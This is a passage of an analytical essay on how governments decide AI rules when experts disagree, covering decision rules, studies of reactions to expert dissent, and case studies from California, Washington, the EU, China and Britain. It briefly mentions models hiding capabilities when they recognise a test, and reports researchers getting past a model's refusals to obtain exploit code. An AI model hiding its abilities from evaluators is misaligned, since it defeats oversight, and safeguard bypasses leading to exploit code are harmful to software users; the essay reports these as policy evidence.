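Experts who disagree about AI risk can both support process rules only if the rules' costs are low enough. In the illustrative table, even the sceptic supports the reporting duty at a cost of 0.01 units, but would oppose it if the cost exceeded 0.02. Even above that cost, the duty might be worth having for what it revealed about fraud or other everyday harms, which both experts may want to reduce.

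Some process rules are also much more burdensome than others. Casper and colleagues want developers to commission independent risk assessments, and reply to complaints about the burden by pointing out that the leading companies have already promised similar practices. But a smaller developer that has made no such promise would bear more of the burden. A process rule also becomes a licence if a developer must submit an assessment before release and an official may reject it.

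Opponents also fear that a light rule will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the new evidence persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is meant to work. That answer holds if governments follow the evidence, but new reporting systems also create staff and habits that make further regulation easier, whatever the reports contain.

Even a small risk that a reporting duty leads to unjustified licensing can change the sceptic's advice. The sceptic estimates that the duty has a net benefit of 0.01 units and that licensing has a net loss of 9.6. The sceptic should therefore oppose the duty if it raises the chance of unjustified licensing by more than about one in a thousand. The worried expert sees a greater chance of licensing as an advantage, so the two can disagree about the duty even if both think it is worthwhile in itself.

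A government can reduce this disagreement by committing in advance to how it will respond to evidence. Transformer's *What would evidence-based AI policy* outlines a tripwire, an agreed capability that would trigger restrictions if a model were found to have it. For example, before releasing such a model, a company might have to ensure that a determined user couldn't get dangerous advice from it. A tripwire assures sceptics that the restrictions won't apply without evidence, and worried experts that they will apply once the evidence exists.

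Tripwires depend on tests that can detect the capability, and models that recognise a test may hide what they can do. Tripwires also need officials who can run the tests and enforce the restrictions. *Radical Optionality*, a 2026 paper, argues for building that capacity now because it will take years.

### Why strong precaution can forbid everything

Sunstein objects to the strong version of the precautionary principle mainly because it gives no guidance, not because it leads to too much regulation. He thinks that regulating, not regulating and everything in between all create risks. A government that applied the principle consistently would forbid developers to release an AI system until they had proved it safe, but it would also have to allow the system until it had proved that a ban wouldn't cause deaths, perhaps by delaying a new drug.

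He suggests that people find the principle helpful only because they overlook some of the risks. They feel losses more than missed gains, and they tend to neglect the side effects of regulation. With AI, a disaster is easier to picture than the patients who would have been saved by a treatment that was never developed.

Sachs's version avoids the paralysis by putting the burden of proof on firms rather than regulators. This gives clear guidance, but supporters have to explain why the risks of a technology should count more than the risks of restricting it. For AI, they could argue that developers profit from the technology, know the most about it, and may be unable to withdraw it. Those reasons are weaker for a product the developer can switch off.

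Sunstein's objection doesn't apply to the weak version, and he agrees that even a low risk can justify regulation. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) later considered the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case. He calls this rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general but attractive under four conditions, one of which is that the worst cases are very bad and not improbable.

Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, applies the maxmin rule to technologies such as AI. He draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who thought the rule most suitable when nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little about what they would give up by taking the cautious option, and the other options could have unacceptable results. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic.

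Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of the estimates could inadvertently strengthen the case for maximin, because Rawls's first condition is met if nobody can give a reliable probability of an AI catastrophe. Gardiner's condition limits this argument, because somebody still has to make a rough judgement that the threat is realistic.

The second condition is the hardest to meet. Many people would care a great deal about the benefits lost under a ban, though few would miss those lost under a reporting duty. Sunstein warns against eliminating the worst case if doing so would impose high costs, create new dangers or prevent potential "miracles". He leaves the matter open and describes the end of his essay as a "(mildly desperate) request for help".

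### Minimax regret

Maxmin ignores what the minister loses by acting if the sceptic is right. Minimax regret, a rule that Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, takes this into account without needing probabilities for the experts. The minister works out how much worse each option would be than the best option if a particular expert were right. This difference is the option's regret:

$$R_i(a)=L_i(a)-\min_b L_i(b).$$

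As before, *L<sub>i</sub>(a)* is the expected loss from option *a* if expert *i* is right. The minister then chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. The table applies this method to the earlier example of a rule that costs 5 units and halves the danger.

| Option | Regret if the sceptic is right | Regret if the worried expert is right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
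| Act | 4.95 | 0 | 4.95 |

A minister who minimises the largest regret would regulate, because regulating unnecessarily would be a smaller mistake than failing to regulate a real danger. But minimax regret favours regulation less than maxmin does. A minister using maxmin would accept the regulation at any cost up to 12.5, while one using minimax regret would accept it only up to about 6.3.

The minister would get that same lower limit by averaging the two experts' estimates equally. With two options and two experts, minimax regret always gives the same answer as an equal average, so it doesn't really avoid the problem of weights. On a larger panel, its answer depends only on the highest and lowest estimates. Adding ten experts who say 5% would change nothing, but adding one who says 70% would raise the acceptable cost from 6.3 to about 17.5.

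Another weakness of choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret is that an option the minister rejects can change the decision. Suppose the rule costs 7 units instead of 5. The largest regret is then 6.95 for adopting it and 5.5 for waiting, so the minister waits. Then somebody proposes a ban that costs 15 units and removes 90% of the danger. If the worried expert is right, the ban is the best option, and the regret from waiting rises to 7.5. The largest regret is still 6.95 for the rule and is 14.91 for the ban, so the minister now adopts the rule. A campaigner who wanted only the rule could therefore get it by proposing a ban that had no chance of passing.

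## How officials and the public respond to expert dissent

Decision rules such as maxmin and minimax regret start from the experts' estimates, but a minister usually has an opinion already and may hardly change it after hearing the experts. Voters who see experts disagree may also stop supporting a measure the minister thinks worthwhile. Most experiments on these reactions concern climate and other scientific topics, and very few concern AI.

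### How far climate officials changed their minds

In *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues report an experiment with 217 policymakers at the 2015 Paris conference, where Berger and Bosetti also ran their urn experiment. About half were negotiators, and eight were heads of delegation. Each first estimated how likely it was that warming by 2100 would be below 2°C, 2–3°C, 3–4°C or above 4°C if countries kept their pledges. The median estimate for staying below 2°C, the goal the conference went on to adopt, was 8%.

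Interviewers then showed the policymakers one possible path for global emissions, along with the warming that 30 climate models predicted for it, and asked them to estimate the four probabilities again. About 19% of the policymakers adopted the models' forecasts almost exactly and 61% moved towards them, but 18% didn't change any of their figures. On the researchers' measure of distance, the average gap between the policymakers and the models shrank by about a fifth, from 0.41 to 0.32.

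Suppose one minister thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% and another thinks it is 10%. Both hear that a panel of experts puts it at 5% on average, and each moves a fifth of the way toward that figure, to 1.8% and 9%. On the illustrative figures in the first section, licensing was worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe was above 2.5%, so the first minister would still reject it and the second would still adopt it.

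Bosetti and colleagues argue that anyone without private information should have adopted the models' forecasts, but this is too strict because climate models share assumptions and could all be wrong together. Some policymakers may also have considered how likely the emissions path was, although the researchers asked them to take it as given. Only 18% gave probabilities that added up to 100%. The researchers rescaled the rest, but their main findings also held with the original figures.

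An official's role seems to matter as well as expertise. Negotiators ended up further from the models than other policymakers, perhaps because they were reluctant to depart from their countries' official positions. The researchers repeated the experiment with 113 business students who had spent months preparing to play delegates in a mock negotiation. The students started with similar opinions but moved closer to the models. They had also been less confident in their first answers, with a median of 4 on a seven-point scale, compared with the policymakers' 5.

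The researchers also varied how they presented the forecasts. Everyone saw a box covering the middle 90% of the models' predictions. A third of the policymakers saw nothing else, a third also saw a dot for each model outside the box, and a third saw a dot for every model. Policymakers who saw every model were more likely to move towards the forecasts. Adding only the outliers made no difference.

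The evidence for this format is modest. Its advantage was no longer significant when the researchers measured the overall distance between the policymakers' answers and the forecasts, and it didn't appear among the students. Still, the result doesn't support the fear that officials will ignore science if they see how much the models differ. Officials may respond differently to disagreement among human experts, who sometimes call each other irresponsible in public.

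### Dissent and public support

Even a little expert dissent can reduce public support for a policy. *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (Aklin and Urpelainen, 2014) reports a survey of 1,000 Americans that varied what they heard about agreement among scientists. A small sceptical minority was enough to make people more doubtful that an environmental problem existed and less willing to support action on it. Support was highest among people who heard nothing about the scientific debate. Aklin and Urpelainen infer that people assume almost all scientists agree unless told otherwise. If so, a campaign announcing that 80% of scientists agree could reduce support for its own cause.

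*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covers 68 experiments with almost 39,000 participants, sorted by the kind of uncertainty that people read about. Disagreement among experts accounted for most of the cases in which uncertainty lowered people's belief in a message, their trust in it or their willingness to follow its advice. Numerical ranges and probabilities never had a harmful effect in these experiments. This difference resembles the distinction between conflict and imprecision, and it fits Smithson's hypothesis better than the insurers' premiums did.

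However, Gustafson and Rice counted significant results instead of averaging effect sizes, and many of the samples were small. They also report that disagreement never had a positive effect, but their table includes an experiment on electromagnetic fields in which disagreement improved people's rating of the state of scientific knowledge.

Reading about disagreement makes people's attitudes slightly less favorable on average. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025) combined 43 articles in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* and found a drop of 0.12 standard deviations. If half of an audience would otherwise support a measure, a drop of that size would leave about 45% in support. That could decide a close vote but wouldn't defeat a popular measure. Numerical uncertainty lowered attitudes by 0.15 standard deviations, which casts doubt on Gustafson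 and Rice's conclusion that ranges are harmless.

Guo and colleagues found that disagreement had no effect on credibility. In *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) examined uncertainty of all kinds and found no overall effect on trust in the source, with null results in 23 of 28 studies. These experiments therefore give little support to models of credibility in which contradiction makes listeners trust experts less. But most of the studies that Dries and colleagues reviewed used invented communicators, and one message in a survey is little like a public controversy that lasts for years.

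The same information about expert opinion can also move people in opposite directions, which averages can hide. Gustafson and Rice's review describes an experiment by Aklin and Urpelainen that compared agreement levels of 60%, 80% and 98%. Greater agreement raised support only among people who already trusted scientists. It lowered support among people who didn't, possibly because near-unanimity looked like collusion. In another experiment in the review, reading about a dispute over vaccine safety made supporters of vaccines more supportive and opponents more opposed. Visible dissent may therefore be more likely to let people keep their existing opinions than to change them.

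### Unknown odds without a quarrel

People don't always react to unknown odds when nobody points them out. Brañas-Garza, Cabrales and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of ambiguity in strategic environments*, tested this on a representative sample of 1,500 people in Spain. Each participant was in a group of five and had €5 in a safe that a thief might empty. Members could privately give money towards a better safe. If the group gave enough, a theft became much less likely.

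Some participants knew the exact chance of theft, while others learned only that it was at least or at most a certain figure. Some knew that the better safe was equally likely to cost €5 or €10, while others knew only that it would cost one or the other. Average contributions were the same in every version, although a model based on the maxmin rule predicted that people would give most when both sets of odds were unknown. The two kinds of ambiguity can't have cancelled each other out, because separate groups faced each kind alone.

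Brañas-Garza and colleagues conclude that policymakers dealing with problems such as climate change needn't worry much about ambiguity. That conclusion would go too far for AI, because the experiment's instructions never pointed out that any odds were missing, and no experts disagreed about them. The researchers suspect that many people have only a vague sense of probabilities even when they know the exact figures, so a range and a precise number may feel much the same. People who want an audience to notice the uncertainty can draw attention to it by starting a public quarrel, in which each side says the other's figure is wrong.

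### Manufactured doubt

*Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes how a small group of American scientists, with support from industry and political think tanks, challenged research on smoking, acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming. A tobacco executive wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product". Many people think a government should wait until scientists stop arguing, so the group only had to persuade them that the argument was continuing, not prove that cigarettes were safe or that the climate was stable.

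Ding, Maibach and colleagues (2011), in *Support for climate policy and societal action are linked to perceptions*, describe organised opponents of American climate laws using the same tactic. They also found that Americans who thought scientists disagreed widely about global warming were less likely to support climate policy. This is only a correlation, and people who dislike a policy may prefer to believe that the science is unsettled.

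Experiments give some support to the causal claim. PsyPost's *New evidence for the Gateway (mis)Belief Model* describes two experiments that showed Americans misinformation, including a fake petition in which thousands of scientists supposedly rejected human-caused climate change. PsyPost reports that even brief exposure could distort people's sense of how much scientists agree, and that this shift tended to reduce their worry and their support for action.

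Publicizing dissent can change an audience's estimate of a risk without changing any expert's mind or falsifying any figures, because audiences rarely know how common the dissent is. Suppose that 98 of 100 experts put the chance of some harm at 25% and the other two put it at 0.1%. The average is 24.5%. If a television debate features one expert from each side, a viewer who gives them equal weight will arrive at 12.55%, about half the true average.

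A dissenter is easy to find, whether or not the majority is right. In a field of 1,000 experts who each have a 1% chance of dissenting, the chance that at least one will dissent is above 99.99%. An outsider therefore learns almost nothing from seeing one dissenter on screen, and needs to know how many experts dissent and who chose that one to appear.

Choosing which experts to cite can also produce alarm. A small minority of AI researchers give very high estimates of the risk from AI, so a campaigner for a ban can always find a qualified expert to cite.

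An outsider can't easily tell manufactured dissent from genuine dissent, because both may come from the same people. A company can find a scientist who sincerely disagrees with the majority and pay for the lectures, reports and publicity, without paying the scientist to lie. The scientist's arguments, credentials and risk estimate would be the same without the company. A minister who learns about the funding can therefore see why the expert is so prominent, but not whether the expert is right.

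Honest and sponsored critics look alike, so it is easy to dismiss an honest critic by accusing them of manufacturing doubt. A writer in the magazine Skeptic warns that an apparent consensus sometimes rests on weak studies that scientists haven't checked rigorously, while those who object are ostracised. Officials who treated every dissenter as a hired sceptic would be unable to discover that a consensus was weak in this way.

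The objection is particularly strong for AI. The campaigns that Oreskes and Conway describe attacked large bodies of evidence about harm that was already happening. No comparable evidence exists about an AI catastrophe, and experts would disagree about it even if no company had anything to gain. The sceptics in the 2023 experiment were mostly forecasters, not industry spokespeople. A minister should therefore discount the prominence of an expert whom a lobbyist has put forward, but still answer the expert's arguments.

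### Reactions to arguments about AI risk

There is little evidence on how people react to competing arguments about AI, and it comes mostly from informal studies of the public. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of about 570 Americans in total. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered, read one argument that AI is risky, and then estimated the chance again.

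In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them. In the first poll, which listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 didn't change them. AI Impacts thinks the counterarguments caused the difference, since estimates rose overall in two later polls that omitted the counterarguments.

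That would be a large effect, but it comes from a poll of 40 people that AI Impacts calls "small and scrappy", and participants were not randomly assigned to see counterarguments or not. The answers were also very noisy. Participants rated a dummy argument about AI's contribution to music production the third most compelling of the eleven.

The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates of the risk. As a reader pointed out in the comments, it gave 5% as an example of the experts' estimates, whereas participants' own estimates had a median of 11% and an average of 24%. Someone who deferred to the experts would have become less worried, so the result may not mean that people distrust experts. In Aklin and Urpelainen's study, people apparently assumed that experts agreed about the problem. On AI, many people may start out more worried than the typical expert, so even a united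 message from experts could reduce their support for regulation.

Few people lowered their estimates of the risk from AI after hearing counterarguments at a Harvard event in March 2026. The writer Nate Soares argued for 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens human extinction, and the physicist Greg Kestin then questioned and challenged him for about 35 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that, of 89 people who answered before and after, 33% raised their estimates and 7% lowered them. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

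The audience had chosen to come, the study had no control group, and Soares and Kestin wrote it themselves. Even so, the contrast with the AI Impacts poll suggests that it may matter which side people hear last. At Harvard, Soares could answer each objection, while the poll's participants read the objections last. A minister who hears a worried expert in the morning and a sceptic in the afternoon may be influenced in the same way.

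Fewer studies examine officials' own views on AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that officials surveyed in 2022 and 2023 tended to support regulation while feeling poorly informed about AI. So uncertainty about the technology doesn't necessarily make officials want to wait. But supporting regulation in a survey doesn't commit officials to act, and they weren't reacting to a dispute between experts.

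No known experiment has given officials conflicting estimates of AI risk. A useful one would give some officials a range that two experts agree on and others two conflicting estimates, then ask each official to decide on a reporting duty, a licensing law and a ban. Until someone runs one, predictions about how ministers would respond have to rely on evidence from climate negotiators, insurers and the public.

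### One voice or open disagreement

If visible dissent weakens support for action, scientific bodies might be tempted to present a united front. The best-known attempt to do this on AI is a one-sentence statement from May 2023. Hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed it to urge the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same kind of priority as pandemics and nuclear war. In a poll that July, 70% of American voters agreed with the statement.

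The experts could agree on the statement because it left out what they disagree about. It gave no probability, so someone who put the risk at 1% could sign it alongside someone who put it at 25%. It also proposed no policy, so although it can help get a minister's attention, it doesn't help the minister choose between a reporting requirement and a ban.

A more ambitious proposal comes from Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*. NeurIPS is the largest academic AI conference, with more than 16,000 people attending in person in 2024. Bommasani argues that many organisations produce evidence about AI and a few summarise it, but that none had an established process for turning it into scientific agreement. NeurIPS could begin with a standing working group, a special category of papers, and debates with surveys of researchers before and after the conference.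 (The United Nations has since created a scientific panel on AI, inspired partly by the IPCC.)

Bommasani also takes the IPCC as a model. Its authors meet repeatedly and try to reach agreement through discussion instead of voting. When they can't agree, they use standard terms for degrees of likelihood and may describe more than one interpretation. Governments review the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto changes that misrepresent the science.

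In response to the objection that AI researchers disagree too much, Bommasani argues that climate scientists once disagreed vehemently too, and that people who are far apart on the main question can still agree on how to measure things. The first topics would be technical, such as which tests of AI models are trustworthy and how to decide which models a rule should cover. The argument is convincing for those topics but less convincing for the probability of catastrophe. Climate scientists could use temperature records and well-tested physics to reach agreement, whereas AI experts disagree even about what should count as evidence.

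Industry influence is another difficulty, because AI companies fund NeurIPS, help run it and send many of its attendees. Bommasani expects conflict-of-interest rules to deal with this, as they do when researchers review papers. But much less is at stake in reviewing one paper than in drafting a statement that could cost an entire industry money. Companies with enough people taking part could create a false impression of agreement, as other companies have done with doubt.

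Bommasani acknowledges that the IPCC's approach may also lead scientists to play down extreme outcomes, because they find it easiest to agree about expected ones. Extreme risks are also where AI experts disagree most. If a sceptic and a worried expert published only a compromise figure, their choice of averaging method could in effect make the minister's decision, since on the earlier figures the plain average of their estimates supports licensing and the logarithmic average doesn't.

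The best evidence for experts presenting a united view comes from climate change, where scientists do agree. *The Gateway Belief Model*, a replication with 6,301 Americans, supports the theory that learning of the scientific consensus changes people's own attitudes, which then makes them more supportive of public action. Some researchers still dislike campaigns built around the 97% agreement figure. A writer at the Cultural Cognition Project, who accepts the consensus and approves of communicating it, argues that years of expensive advertising with such figures are not the way to overcome America's political divide over the climate.

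A claim that experts agree about AI catastrophe would be false, and opponents could disprove it by naming one sceptic. Being open about disagreement seems better, since disagreement has a small average effect on public attitudes and the policymakers in Paris coped well with seeing every model. A scientific body could publish all its members' estimates, with their reasons, so that nobody could present two dissenters as half the field.

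It could also ask its members how likely they think a catastrophe is and which measures they support. Even the sceptic and the worried expert in the first section's table could give a minister the same advice on the reporting duty and the ban.

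## What governments did when AI experts disagreed

Governments have made very different decisions about AI while experts disagreed. California's governor vetoed one AI safety bill and signed a milder one a year later. In May 2026 the Trump administration put off a voluntary scheme, and three weeks later it ordered a company to withhold its best models from all foreigners, effective immediately. Officials usually give reasons for such decisions, but these may not be the real ones, since a politician who has given in to lobbyists may prefer to talk about evidence.

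### California's two bills

SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in August 2024, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and they could have been sued if a model caused a catastrophe. The bill would also have created a state board to oversee these models.

Experts gave Governor Gavin Newsom opposite advice on SB 1047. Of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported the bill and LeCun opposed it. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* also lists the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li among the bill's critics. In a letter that Casper and colleagues quote, Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California told Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties.

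Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Casper and colleagues count the veto among several prominent demands for evidence, and Newsom (2024) did write in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that any California-only approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". But he never mentioned that the experts were divided, and he also wrote that the state couldn't afford to wait for a major catastrophe and that he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve.

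He objected to the bill's design. He said it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might turn out to be just as dangerous, and applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions even when no one used the model for anything risky. The first objection supports a broader law and the second a narrower one. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, complained about this inconsistency in a California State Senate press release and rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked evidence.

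Industry pressure could also explain the veto. Newsom noted near the start of his message that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and several of the largest had lobbied against the bill. Party politics is a weaker explanation, because Newsom, Wiener and Lofgren are all Democrats.

Newsom then asked a group of researchers to propose safeguards for future laws. Li, one of the group's leaders, had vocally opposed SB 1047 and ran an AI startup that had raised $230 million (Fortune, 2024). Newsom seems to have chosen an expert who already agreed with him, but the group's final report, in June 2025, still favoured disclosure by developers, independent testing, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

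Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The new law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. These are mostly process rules, and the law omits SB 1047's shutdown requirement.

SB 53, which Newsom signed, helps test the reasons he gave for vetoing SB 1047 in 2024. Like SB 1047, it applies only to the largest models, which it defines by the computing power used to train them. It reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If focusing on large models had been the decisive flaw in SB 1047, he should have vetoed SB 53 too. Experts also still disagreed about the risk of catastrophe when he signed it. The biggest change was in how much the law required of companies.

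This fits the idea that experts who disagree about the danger can still support the same cheap measure. It fits the lobbying explanation equally well, since companies also prefer cheap rules, and Anthropic publicly endorsed SB 53. California's record therefore shows that a government can act without waiting for experts to agree, but it doesn't show whether their disagreement made the law milder.

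### Three weeks in Washington

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The White House drafted an executive order inviting companies to submit their most advanced models to security agencies up to 90 days before release. On 21 May President Trump called off the signing a few hours before the ceremony.

Trump said he didn't want to do anything that might threaten America's lead over China. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had led a last-minute push against the AI executive order, while Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated they favoured it. Semafor reports that the opponents succeeded by appealing to officials who wanted AI to advance faster, including some on the vice president's staff. Scheduling may also have contributed to the delay, as some of the people who spoke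 to Nextgov for *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said several chief executives couldn't attend the ceremony.

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that the main change cut the review period from 90 days to 30, after industry representatives argued that the longer period would slow releases. Under the official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

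The order bound no developer, so it doesn't count as acting in the sense used here. It was a weak way to gather evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the definition covers too few models, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It also notes that federal policy has shifted from AI safety, such as making systems follow human values, to AI security, such as defending against cyberattacks. The order therefore addressed a danger that companies had already demonstrated and left out loss of control, the danger experts disagree about most.

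### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

Ten days later the same administration took a far more forceful step. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to a few trusted organisations and Fable 5, a version with strong safeguards against misuse, to the general public. Researchers at Amazon then got past some of those safeguards. Fable identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one.

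Experts disagreed about how much the bypass mattered. Anthropic told officials that it was simple and that other available models could do the same things, while officials maintained that it unlocked dangerous abilities, according to a source quoted by Fortune (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down. An official said the two sides had already been talking for hours.

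At 5:21 p.m. the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, including those it employed, access to both models. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone to comply, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

The official reason was national security. The department's letter cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners from every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that, under the department's earlier guidance, using software over the internet isn't an export.

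Most of the outside experts who spoke up thought the government was wrong. More than 100 security leaders asked it to lift the order, according to SC Media. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* quotes Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who read the report on the bypass and wrote that it showed ordinary defensive work. The researchers had given Fable code with known flaws and asked it to review the code for security problems. When it refused, they used a laborious manual process to get scripts for testing repairs.

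Later tests supported the critics. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could reproduce the demonstration, including one of its small, older models. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but Moussouris and the other signatories had reached a similar view before the company published its tests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time.

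An official who feared the worst case could still have defended the suspension, because the government could reverse it, as it did after 18 days, but nobody could undo a cyberattack carried out in the meantime. Anthropic's best reply was that no company can make a model's safeguards perfect, so the same standard would stop every developer from releasing new models. The company has since proposed scoring each bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Such a scale would have let both sides argue about the Amazon report in the same terms.

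At least four other explanations compete with the official one:

- Officials may have been more worried about Mythos than about Fable. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* links the decision to fears that China had gained access to it.
- Sacks, a White House adviser, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the bypass. In that case the government may have been reacting to the refusal as much as to the danger.
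- The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, recounts that the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Senator Mark Warner questioned whether national security was the real motive.
- The government may simply have been unprepared. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, said that officials had dismissed the risks and so hadn't hired the experts they needed, which left them with an "almost vibes-based system".

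Hostility to Anthropic can't fully explain the government's action, because two weeks later it asked OpenAI to limit its release of GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress, a frequent critic of the administration, concedes that another president might have done something similar to Anthropic. But the government didn't impose export controls on OpenAI, and the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) asked in a letter whether the department had judged all models by the same standard. Khan's explanation is the most relevant to a minister considering delay. A government that postpones rules without preparing for trouble may later have to act in an afternoon, using a tool designed for another purpose.

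The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but didn't publish it. In October, Conner still listed many unknowns about the framework, including which models are chosen and who can see the framework. Nobody outside the government can therefore tell what evidence would now lead it to hold back a model.

### A proposed ban

The Sanders–Casar bill to ban superintelligence was introduced in September 2026 and has not become law. Its supporters can cite an October 2025 public statement, signed by Bengio, Hinton and others, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Such a ban would stay in place while experts disagreed, though opponents of regulation use the same disagreement to argue against imposing a ban at all.

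Congress's failure to pass the bill is very weak evidence of how legislators respond to disagreement. Most bills fail, and this one came from the minority side in a Republican-controlled Congress. It would probably have failed even if every AI expert had supported it, because its economic cost would be so high.

### The European Union's postponement

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and imposes strict duties on "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants. Lower-risk uses face only transparency requirements or no new duties. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include loss of control, and report serious incidents.

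Experts and governments argued over the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models until the final weeks of negotiation in 2023. Bengio and other researchers wanted binding duties, while LeCun argued that governments should regulate uses of AI and leave research alone. France, Germany and Italy, two of which had promising AI companies, proposed codes of conduct instead of binding duties. The EU adopted binding duties but limited the strictest ones to a few models.

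The EU AI Act's bans took effect in February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. Most high-risk duties were due to follow in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. They are now due in December 2027 for most high-risk uses and in August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The Commission said it proposed the delay because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply weren't ready and some countries had been slow to appoint regulators.

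The standards were late, but companies had also been lobbying for a postponement. In July 2025 the heads of dozens of large European firms asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused, then changed its mind four months later, when European leaders were worried about falling behind the United States and China.

Disagreement about catastrophe is unlikely to have caused the postponement, because the EU left in force the rules on systemic risk, where experts disagree most. The duties it postponed mostly concern familiar problems such as unfair hiring, for which there is already a good deal of evidence.

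### China's plans

China's public record shows far less about what experts tell the government in private. Some prominent Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, have publicly warned of catastrophe, but outsiders can't tell how much officials listen to them or who argues the other side.

China has regulated AI in stages. Since 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the public have had to follow rules on content, and many need to pass a security assessment first. A general AI law appeared in the government's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but was not enacted. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system.

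That month Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It also warned that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called it the strongest language on existential risk from such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

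The most obvious explanation for the essay is that the worried experts have persuaded China's leaders, but there are others. The party controls Qiushi, so the essay may be preparing readers for a decision that leaders have already made for other reasons. China's existing AI rules also serve political censorship, and new ones might too. Rivalry with the United States could discourage strict rules, which might slow Chinese companies down, or encourage talk of safety, which might help China shape international standards. So far there is a promise to act but no draft law.

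### Britain's lockdown

Governments faced a similar problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Rational policymaking during a pandemic* (2021), Loïc Berger and colleagues divide the uncertainty into three layers. First, a single model of an epidemic gives only probabilities. Second, different models give different probabilities, and nobody knows which model is best. Third, every available model may be wrong in a way nobody has noticed. They argue that using decision theory, even informally, would make policymaking more responsible and transparent.

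British scientists disagreed publicly in March 2020 about how to respond to Covid-19. On 13 March Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, said that about 60% of the population might need to become infected for the country to gain herd immunity. The next day more than 200 scientists called for immediate, tougher measures. On 16 March a team at Imperial College London estimated that an unchecked epidemic would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain, and that about 250,000 would die even with moderate restrictions. A week later Prime Minister Boris Johnson ordered people to stay at home, saying the health service would otherwise be unable to cope.

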